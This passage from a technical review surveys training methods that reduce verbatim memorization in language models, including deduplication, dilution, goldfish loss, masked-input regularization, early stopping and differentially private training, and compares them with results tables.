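Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that the definition of a duplicate should depend on the model, because texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates in training as models become more capable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that wording matters most, since they used small models. A translation could also reinforce what a passage says without helping the model recite its exact words.

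### Dilution and order

Developers can also leave the copies in place and add more of the other text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models, which had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, one model trained on the web text alone and another on the same text with planted material, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions.

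The researchers first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted material. They then randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. Because the items that the models never saw were chosen at random, they make a good control for unseen text. All the copies together made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

The 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every test when the same number of copies was spread across 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion. The copies were about five times as far apart in the larger corpus, so the model could forget more of each one before the next, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

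Passages with many copies remained detectable even when diluted in a larger training set. Wei and colleagues used the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens to try to distinguish planted book passages from unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.54 for passages with one copy, 0.73 for 16 copies and 0.996 for 64. It takes more copies to produce exact recall than to lower the loss detectably. In the model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a lower loss than unseen ones, but exact recall began to differ only at 16 copies.

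Training on five times as much text also takes about five times as much computation. The added text has to be new, since going through the same corpus five times leaves the passage's share unchanged and exposes the model to it more often. If the new text contains more copies of the passage, as it may for a popular book or a software licence, the dilution is weaker.

The timing of the copies also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the copies only during a particular half or quarter of training. The finished model hadn't memorized the text when the copies appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. The researchers recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

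This method requires no extra computation, but the developer has to know which text is sensitive and place every copy of it early in training. The model would presumably also forget useful facts that appear only in that text. It is also unclear how well the method works for large models. Wei and colleagues tested it only at 1 billion parameters, and Eichin and colleagues found that later training erodes memorized passages less in larger models.

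### Position in the context window, and batch size

A model reads its training text in sequences the length of its context window, the most text it can process at once. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* trained models on 83 billion tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens. About 98% of the data was educational web text, and the rest was book excerpts that each filled a whole window. Groups of 500 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times.

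Recall was strongest for text at the start of the window. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had been trained on 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the prompt came from slightly further into the excerpt, and longer prompts only partly restored it. The researchers also trained a model that couldn't use the special token marking the start of a document. It reproduced text from the start of the window just as well, so the opening words themselves seem to trigger recall.

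The researchers then tested whether moving text away from the start of the window would prevent recall. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with random text from other books and trained new models. The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter models reproduced the next 500 tokens of a repeated passage when given the preceding 500. Overlap measures how much of the true text appears in the output in the right order, and unrelated passages score about 0.18.

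| Copies | Overlap, text at the start | Overlap, text moved | Perplexity, text at the start | Perplexity, text moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 16.1 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.179 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.184 | 1.02 | 3.67 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.181 | 1.01 | 3.64 |

Moving the text reduced recitation to the level of unrelated passages, even after 128 exposures. But judging by its perplexity, the model still retained a lot. The typical probability it gave the true tokens rose from about 1% after one exposure to just over 25% after 128. That is far too low to extract a long passage with these prompts, but other prompts might work better. The test prompts began with the passage itself, whereas in training 4,000 tokens of other text came first. Putting that much other text before the passage in the prompt would be a harder test of the method.

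The experiment also moved the repeated text deeper into the window and put random text in place of the words that had always come before it, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. In ordinary training, developers usually join documents at random before cutting them into windows, so a repeated passage may already appear at many different positions.

Moving sensitive text requires the developer to identify it in advance, as with ordering, and to fill the start of each window with something else. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, but the models predicted Wikipedia text less well, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 22.3 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 13.2 to 15.7 for the largest. A developer who doesn't want to move text can instead leave some tokens out of the loss, as *Apertus* did.

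Batch size had a smaller effect. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text with batches of 0.5 million to 2 million tokens. The smallest batches lowered overlap by up to 0.15, mostly for excerpts with more than 32 copies. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that gains from an exposure fade faster with smaller batches. The model with the smallest batches also predicted Wikipedia text better, with a perplexity of 18.7, compared with 22.9 for the model with the largest. However, it needed four times as many updates, and small batches are harder to divide among many chips. Because the number of updates changed along with the batch size, it is unclear which of the two affected recall.

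### Training on rewritten text

A developer can also have a language model reword documents before training on them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewrites as a standard ingredient of pretraining data. Developers use them mainly because good text is scarce. In one experiment with only 5 billion tokens of original text, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on this text alone got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites from a model of the same size improved the results at every training budget tested.

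Rewriting adds to the computation needed for training. Roberts and colleagues estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ operations per token, and that rewriting with a model of $N_r$ parameters takes $4N_r$. If the two models are the same size, rewriting a token therefore takes two-thirds as much computation as training on it. They measured loss, not recall, so their results don't show whether models trained on rewrites recite less of their training text.

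In measurements by Shilov and colleagues, ten paraphrases of a passage strengthened the model's memory of the original about as much as one to three exact copies. But a paraphrase usually keeps the facts, which a model can learn without learning the original wording.

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrased versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. They could still recover personal details from these models. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at producing these details than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. Varied wording seems to have made the details easier to retrieve in new contexts. Paraphrasing may be an acceptable tradeoff for copyright, since facts are generally not protected, but it could increase the risk to privacy.

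For private data, the rewriting has to change the details themselves. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, using fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They generated 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 more that each contained an invented drug name, with 1 to 64 copies of each. They then measured the probability the fine-tuned models gave the drug name, given the preceding text of the record.

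One instruction for rewriting the records was to preserve every medical fact, so a rewrite could keep the invented drug name. Another was to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient with a plausible alternative, and this gave better privacy with every rewriting model in the comparison. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the fine-tuned models gave the drug names little probability, even for records with 64 copies. The protection probably comes mostly from removing the drug names, since a model can't memorize a name that is no longer in its training data. Software that removed only people's names, addresses and similar identifiers gave little protection because it left the drug names in place.

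Zhao and colleagues also compared one pass over five different rewrites of each record with five passes over a single rewrite. The five rewrites took more work to produce but gave no clear benefit, and the single rewrite did slightly better overall. A plausible reason is that the test measured whether the model could produce one drug name, not a long passage, and varying the words around a name does little to hide it if the name stays the same.

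Training on generated text after pretraining can also reduce recall. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) further trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on text the models had generated themselves. At the higher of two learning rates, both models reproduced much less of their original training data in prefix tests. They also assigned that data a lower probability, so the drop wasn't only a result of testing the most probable output.

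## Choices about the loss and the optimizer that reduce verbatim retention

Changing the training data protects only the passages that a developer can find, and near-copies often remain. Researchers have therefore also changed the loss and the optimizer so that a model retains less of the exact wording of any text it trains on. Two of these methods, goldfish loss and differentially private training, have nearly eliminated recitation in tests on pretrained models. Weight decay, dropout and masking part of the input can reduce overfitting, but there is much less evidence that they reduce recitation.

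### Goldfish loss

Ordinary next-token training scores every token of a passage each time the passage appears. Hans and colleagues designed goldfish loss to leave about one token in $k$ out of the score:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{T} G_i\,\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for a scored one, and $|G|$ is the number of scored tokens. The dropped tokens stay in the input as context for later ones. This is the reverse of masked-word prediction, which hides the chosen tokens and scores only those.

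When a token is dropped from the loss, training doesn't teach the model to predict it at that point in the passage. To recite the passage, the model must therefore predict the token from general language patterns. If the prediction is wrong, the text so far no longer matches the passage, and the model usually stops reciting it.

Dropping one in $k$ tokens from the loss works only if training drops the same tokens from every copy of the passage. If it drops tokens at random, a given token's chance of never being scored in $n$ exposures is $k^{-n}$. With $k=4$, that is 25% after one exposure and 1.6% after three, so random dropping only delays memorization, much as fresh masks do in BERT-style training. Dropping every $k$-th position in the training sequence has a similar weakness, because two copies of a news article may start at different positions.

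Hans and colleagues instead use the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to drop from the loss. They hash the last $h$ tokens to an effectively random number between 0 and 1, and drop the next token if that number is below $1/k$. The same $h$ tokens always give the same number, so the same token is dropped wherever the passage appears.

The choice of $h$ is a compromise. With $h=7$, training might always drop the word that follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and", and the model might never learn that the next word is "Power". A longer context makes this less likely, because long sequences of words seldom recur except in copies. But a longer context also leaves more tokens at the start of a document without enough preceding text to hash, and gives small edits more chances to change the hash. The researchers chose 13 tokens and recommend standardizing details such as unusual spaces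 and hyphens before hashing.

A simple calculation shows why a few missing tokens can protect a long passage. After ordinary training, a model that gives each token a probability of 0.999 has a 77.4% chance of reciting 256 tokens. With $k=3$, training drops a third of the tokens. If the model gives each dropped token a probability of 0.95, the chance becomes

$$0.999^{\,2\times256/3}\times 0.95^{\,256/3} \approx 1.06\%$$

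For a 16-token passage, the same assumptions give a 98.4% chance of verbatim reproduction under ordinary training and 75.3% under goldfish loss. The method therefore protects long passages much better than short ones, and a phone number may contain no dropped token.

The result also depends on how predictable the dropped tokens are. With $k=50$, only about five of the 256 tokens drop out. If the model guesses each one with probability 0.95, it has a 77% chance of reciting the passage. At a probability of 0.2, which is more typical of a surprising word, the chance falls to 0.03%. Dropping so few tokens can therefore protect a novel but leave a predictable legal notice easy to recite.

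### Tests with and without goldfish loss

To make memorization as likely as possible, Hans and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B for 100 further passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with the ordinary loss and none with goldfish loss at $k=4$.

They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 50 copies of each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. With $k=3$ or $k=4$, overlap between the models' output and these passages was mostly in the same range as for a model that had never trained on them. With $k=4$, 81% of the first errors fell exactly on a dropped token, as expected from the method.

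In the researchers' comparison, random masks were only slightly less effective than hashed ones at preventing memorization, a smaller difference than one would expect from the argument for hashing. With a random mask and $k=4$, each token is included in the loss about 37 times over 50 exposures. More repetition might have widened the difference, since every token keeps being included under random masks, while the tokens dropped by a hashed mask never are.

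*Positional Fragility in LLMs* repeated the test with larger models and longer passages. It trained goldfish versions of its 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on the same mix of web text and book excerpts, using $k=50$ and hashing the preceding 50 tokens. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's output had an overlap above 0.95 with most of the true 500-token continuations, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Overlap still increased with model size and exposure count, so the method weakened the usual effects of size and repetition without removing them.

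These models performed about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly at 1 billion parameters, from 18.7 to 19.0, but fell from 13.2 to 12.4 at 8 billion. The paper suggests that goldfish loss may help larger models, but there was only one model of each kind at each size, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The Apertus models used the same settings at a far larger scale, training on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, tested them on book excerpts planted in the training data. For excerpts that appeared 128 times, the overlap between the 70-billion-parameter model's output and the true continuation averaged 0.188, compared with 0.178 for excerpts that were not in the training data.

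A model can have low overlap because it writes badly. Under greedy decoding, Apertus often fell into repetitive loops, which would lower its overlap with any text. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which produced text almost as varied as the originals. Overlap remained close to the level for unseen excerpts.

Goldfish loss alone probably doesn't explain this result. With $k=50$, training scores an average of about 49 tokens between dropped ones. If Apertus had memorized those tokens, it should have recited stretches of that length before its first mistake. But its longest exact match averaged only six or seven tokens after 128 exposures, against five for unseen excerpts, so it had apparently not memorized even the tokens that training scored.

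Dilution is a likely reason. One set of excerpts appeared during the first 9 trillion tokens of training, so 128 evenly spaced copies would have been about 70 billion tokens apart. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, with 83 billion training tokens, the gap was about 0.65 billion tokens. Apertus had no comparison model trained with the ordinary loss, so the smaller experiment is better evidence for the effect of goldfish loss itself.

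Among the 5% of excerpts that Apertus reproduced best, those from the first 9 trillion tokens had more overlap than those from the next 3 trillion. Wei and colleagues had found the opposite in their *Hubble* models, which memorized late copies most strongly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets of excerpts may have differed in difficulty.

### Text that goldfish loss doesn't protect

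Small edits to a passage can undo the protection by changing the hash that decides which tokens to drop from the loss. When the hash covers the previous 50 tokens, one changed token alters the hash for each of the next 50 positions. Training on the edited version then includes most of the tokens that the first version left out. If each version drops one token in 50 ($k=50$), the chance that two unrelated masks both drop a given token is one in 2,500.

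In Apertus, differences between copies of the same text changed the mask. Of 10,672 excerpts, 22 had an overlap of at least 0.7, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The planted excerpts had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web copies often broke lines elsewhere. Every 50-token context therefore contained at least one line break that could differ, which was enough to change the mask throughout the passage. Differences in how the tokenizer split words had the same effect.

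With a hash context of 13 tokens, the two masks agree again once 13 unchanged tokens have passed after an edit. A shorter context would make them agree sooner, but training would then never score some common phrases, as in the "Water and Power" example. Neither a shorter nor a longer context helps much with text that people quote in many slightly different versions, which deduplication also tends to miss.

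Goldfish loss also does little to hide whether a document was in the training data. Hans and colleagues tried to distinguish 2,000 Wikipedia passages in their models' training data from 2,000 that were not. The table shows the share of training passages they identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. One method used the model's loss on the passage. The other divided that loss by the passage's size after ordinary file compression, which corrects for text that is easy to predict.

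| Training loss | Identified from the model's loss | Identified from loss and compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Goldfish, $k=32$ | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| Goldfish, $k=4$ | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, $k=3$ | 3.5% | 69.5% |

The better method still identified most passages as training data when the loss excluded a third of their tokens. This is unsurprising because the model still trains on the other two-thirds. A hospital that wants to conceal whose records it used would therefore need to do more than prevent the model from reciting them.

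A model can also retain the content of a passage. In the test with 100 articles, a model that had never trained on them scored 5% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 75% for the goldfish model and 97% for the ordinary one. The goldfish model may therefore paraphrase an article that it can't recite. This is useful if the aim is to learn facts without copying prose, but it would be a problem if the facts were private.

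A user can also search for the missing tokens. Hans and colleagues tried this with a beam search, keeping 30 continuations at each step. The model with $k=3$ still resisted extraction, but for larger values of $k$ the search recovered noticeably more text than greedy decoding. Neither *Positional Fragility in LLMs* nor the Apertus tests used this kind of search, so the protection at $k=50$ may be weaker than their results suggest.

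The main drawback of the goldfish loss in ordinary use is that each pass scores fewer tokens. With $k=4$, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to score 20 billion, which takes about a third more computation. With $k=50$, the increase is only about 2%. Hans and colleagues found that ordinary and goldfish models reached nearly the same loss on new text when trained on the same number of scored tokens. Developers can also apply the goldfish loss only to sources where copying would be a serious problem.

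### Adding a loss on partly masked text

Goldfish loss changes which tokens count in the loss. Another approach keeps every token in the loss but hides some of the words that the model could use to recognize the passage. Chen and colleagues had shown that this delays overfitting. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added it to ordinary training as a second loss, which they call masked-input regularization:

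$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda\,L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ is the same text with some tokens masked. The model predicts tokens from left to right in both versions, and the correct answers are always the original tokens. The researchers drew the masking rate for each sequence at random between 0 and 50%, and gave the second loss a weight $\lambda$ of 0.4.

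They explain the idea with a simplified model in which each example has a part $C$ that identifies the example, a part $S$ that helps predict the answer in general, and an answer $Y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. In a real document, $C$ might be an unusual name and $S$ the grammar of the sentence. The model's prediction is

$$\theta = \phi(C)\cdot w + b\cdot S$$

The weights $w$ can store the answers to individual examples, since $\phi(C)$ works like an identifier for each one. The weights $b$ hold a rule that also applies to new examples. Training penalizes large weights in both $w$ and $b$.

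As the model gets larger, it can store the answers with smaller and smaller weights in $w$, so storing them adds almost no penalty, while using the general rule still adds one. Ordinary training therefore relies more and more on $w$, and $b$ shrinks towards zero. The resulting model fits its training data perfectly but can only guess the labels of new examples.

Masking changes this because it sometimes hides $C$ and leaves $S$ visible. Memorization doesn't help then, so the model can lower its loss only by learning the general rule. At the masking rates the researchers chose, this happens for one example in six. They prove that the magnitude of $b$ then stays above zero however large the model becomes, and that under certain conditions this lowers the loss on new examples.

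The proof doesn't imply that the model forgets its training data. In the version of the model with squared error, one can also solve for the part of the prediction that depends on $w$. For a very large model and an unmasked training example, the full prediction is

$$\theta = Y + \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,b\cdot S$$

where $\beta$ is $\lambda$ times the chance of hiding only $C$, and $\alpha$ is 1 plus $\lambda$ times the chance of hiding neither part. With the chosen settings, the fraction is about 0.05. The model thus returns almost exactly the stored answer whenever it can see the whole example. It has learned the general rule in addition to the answers, so a prefix test might find just as much memorization as before.

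Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of web text. Masked-input regularization lowered the largest model's loss on unseen text from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five training runs, but lowered the smallest model's loss by only 0.006. The method also helped on computer code. The researchers estimate that, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much original text.

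The largest model also improved by 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But without the method it had scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the improvement may be weak evidence of better abilities. The second loss also requires a second pass through the network for each batch, so the method is better suited to developers with plenty of computing power but little data.

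None of these experiments tested whether the models could recite their training text. The improvement in loss is evidence that the models predict new text better, but models can predict better while also memorizing more, as Tirumala and colleagues found when they increased model size.

### Weight decay and dropout

Xu and colleagues also reexamined a reported advantage of masked diffusion models on repeated data. Earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both diffusion and next-token models. Xu and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for their 140-million-parameter models and 1.6 for the two larger sizes. The table shows the loss on unseen text after repeated training on 100 million tokens.

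| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The diffusion models did much better than the next-token models when weight decay was weak, but the next-token models had slightly lower losses when it was strong. The comparison isn't exact because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss. The researchers conclude that weak regularization of the next-token models explains most of the earlier gap.

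For the strongly regularized next-token models, Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes as well as weight decay, while for the diffusion models they changed only weight decay. Even so, the results make it harder to treat slower overfitting as specific to masked training. They don't rule out an effect of masking, since the diffusion models performed well on repeated data under weak weight decay and masked-input regularization improved even the strongly regularized models.

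The weighting formula of Bergsma and colleagues suggests a way that strong weight decay could affect memorization. In the 257-million-parameter model, weight decay shrank the parameters by about 0.16% per step at the highest learning rate. At that rate, an update's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after about 625 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data. With the weaker settings, the same decline would take 50,000 steps.

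Strong weight decay should therefore help a model forget text it saw long ago and never again. But when a passage appears on every pass, the model trains on it again before the last update has faded, as happened with the heavily copied passages that Eichin and colleagues studied in Pythia.

In direct tests of recitation, models trained with weight decay at ordinary strength still reproduced training text verbatim. Hans and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in the experiment where the ordinary model memorized 84 of 100 articles. That was a weak test of weight decay, because training lasted only 100 steps and the decay shrank the parameters by only 0.4%. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* used the same weight decay for its 8-billion-parameter model over a much longer run, and that model recited most of its heavily repeated excerpts. Xu and colleagues did not run extraction tests at the much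 higher weight decay settings that worked best for them.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network's internal signals at each training step, so that predictions don't depend too heavily on any one of them. Hans and colleagues cite earlier studies that found dropout and weight decay insufficient to prevent memorization in large language models. Dropout probably falls short because it changes which signals are switched off on each pass but leaves the correct answer the same. Every token of a repeated passage still counts in the loss, and different parts of the network can all learn to predict the passage.

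Dropout may still slow memorization. But in Xu and colleagues' comparison, the next-token models trained with weak weight decay had the highest losses despite 10% dropout. Dropout at that rate left plenty of room for improvement on repeated data, so a developer can't assume it will prevent recitation.

### Early stopping

A developer can also stop training before the model has time to memorize. The usual rule is to stop when the loss on unseen text is lowest, because further training would make predictions worse. This limits overfitting, but the model may already recite many passages by then.

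In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured memorization during fine-tuning. They trained models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes over as many as 5,000 examples, including news summaries, medical questions and instructions. After each pass, they ran a greedy prefix test with prefixes of 12 to 20 tokens and 20-token continuations. Memorization rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before the loss on unseen text reached its minimum.

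To catch memorization sooner, the researchers also measured partial recitation. They calculated the share of four-, five- and six-token runs in the true continuation that appeared anywhere in the model's output. Examples that the model later recited in full usually scored high on the previous training pass. They stopped training when the average score exceeded 20%.

They compared this rule with two changes to the loss. One penalized the model for becoming much more confident in a short run of tokens than it had been before fine-tuning. The other was a version of goldfish loss that dropped tokens at random. The table averages the results for six models, from Pythia 2.8B to Llama 3 70B.

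| Method | Continuations recited | Gap to the best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 0 |
| Early stopping on partial recitation | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Penalty on confident short runs | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Goldfish loss with random dropping | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Early stopping cut recitation by more than half, but it lowered performance more than the other methods did and left more recitation. It also can't prevent memorization that happens at the very start of training. Slack and Al Moubayed found that models memorized many medical phrases and questions within two passes over the data and continued to recite them. Some of these may be common phrases, since the continuations were only 20 tokens long and the study didn't compare them with unseen text.

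Random dropping works even though almost every token would be scored at least once over eight passes. Training still scores each token fewer times, which may matter more when there are only a few passes. A test with many more passes would show whether the protection lasts.

Early stopping is harder to apply to pretraining, where the loss on new text usually keeps falling until the end. Eichin and colleagues found early signs of memorization in Pythia within the first 1% of training, when stopping would have left the model almost useless.

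### Differentially private training

The methods so far reduce memorization in tests but guarantee nothing. Differentially private training limits mathematically how much any one training example can change the finished model. It does this by changing how the optimizer combines the gradients of a batch:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

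Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples. If its length $\lVert g_i\rVert$ exceeds a limit $C$, the optimizer clips it, scaling it down to length $C$. The optimizer then adds random noise to each parameter's summed gradient, in proportion to $C$ and a chosen noise level $\sigma$. Clipping prevents an unusual passage from making a large change, and the noise makes its remaining effect hard to detect.

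The guarantee compares training on a dataset $D$ with training on a dataset $D'$ that differs in one example. For any possible outcome $E$, such as the finished model reciting a certain phone number,

$$\Pr[E \text{ after training on } D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[E \text{ after training on } D'] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. The probabilities cover the randomness in training as well as in the model's output.

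In 2025, Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$. If four digits of a phone number appear in only one sequence, a model trained without that sequence would have a one in 10,000 chance of guessing them. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most about 0.07%.

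The limit weakens quickly when the same number appears in several sequences, because each copy multiplies the limit by up to 7.4 again. With four copies, it is about 30%. With five, it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, although the actual chance may be far lower. Hans and colleagues suggest that goldfish loss may have an advantage here, because it can drop the same tokens from every exact copy.

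Deduplication therefore matters even with differential privacy. Near-copies also weaken the protection, as do different documents that reveal the same private fact. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences rather than people, so someone mentioned in hundreds of documents has much weaker protection than someone mentioned in one.

Google ran prefix tests on VaultGemma, with prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens each, and found no detectable memorization. This fits the guarantee, though a prefix test can't show that a model has stored nothing.

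By Google's comparison, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The noise hides useful details along with private ones, particularly facts that appear in only a few documents. Feldman's argument implies a drop in performance of this kind, because a model that can't retain rare examples will do worse on new data that resembles them.

Differentially private training also needs more computation. The optimizer has to compute each example's gradient separately before adding the gradients up, and developers use very large batches so that the noise is small compared with the total. Hans and colleagues mention that developers can reduce the computation by pretraining on text that isn't sensitive and using private training only for the rest.

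### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods. Several rows have no measurement of recitation from pretraining.

| Method | What it changes | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss, $k=4$ | Leaves about 25% of tokens out of the loss | Articles recited fell from 84 to 0 out of 100 (Hans and colleagues) | A third more text for the same number of scored tokens; near-copies can defeat it |
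| Goldfish loss, $k=50$ | Leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss | Overlap after 128 exposures fell from above 0.95 for most excerpts to below 0.4 at 8 billion parameters (*Positional Fragility in LLMs*) | About 2% more text; near-copies can defeat it |
| Masked-input regularization | Adds a next-token loss on partly masked text | Loss on unseen text fell from 3.347 to 3.317; no test of recitation (Xu and colleagues) | Two passes through the network per batch |
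| Strong weight decay | Shrinks the parameters more at each step | Loss on unseen text fell from 3.88 to 3.42, together with other tuning; no test of recitation (Xu and colleagues) | Best setting varies with model and dataset size |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network in training | Insufficient to prevent memorization in earlier studies | Repeated text still counts in full in the loss |
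| Early stopping | Ends fine-tuning when partial recitation reaches a threshold | Continuations recited fell from 18.4% to 8.3% (Slack and Al Moubayed) | Task performance 7.8% below the best; hard to use in pretraining |
| Penalty on confident short runs | Adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss | Continuations recited fell from 18.4% to 5.5% (Slack and Al Moubayed) | Task performance 5.0% below the best; the original model has to run alongside |
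| Differentially private training | Clips each example's gradient and adds noise | No detectable memorization in VaultGemma's prefix tests | Performance about five years behind ordinary models; weaker guarantee for repeated text |
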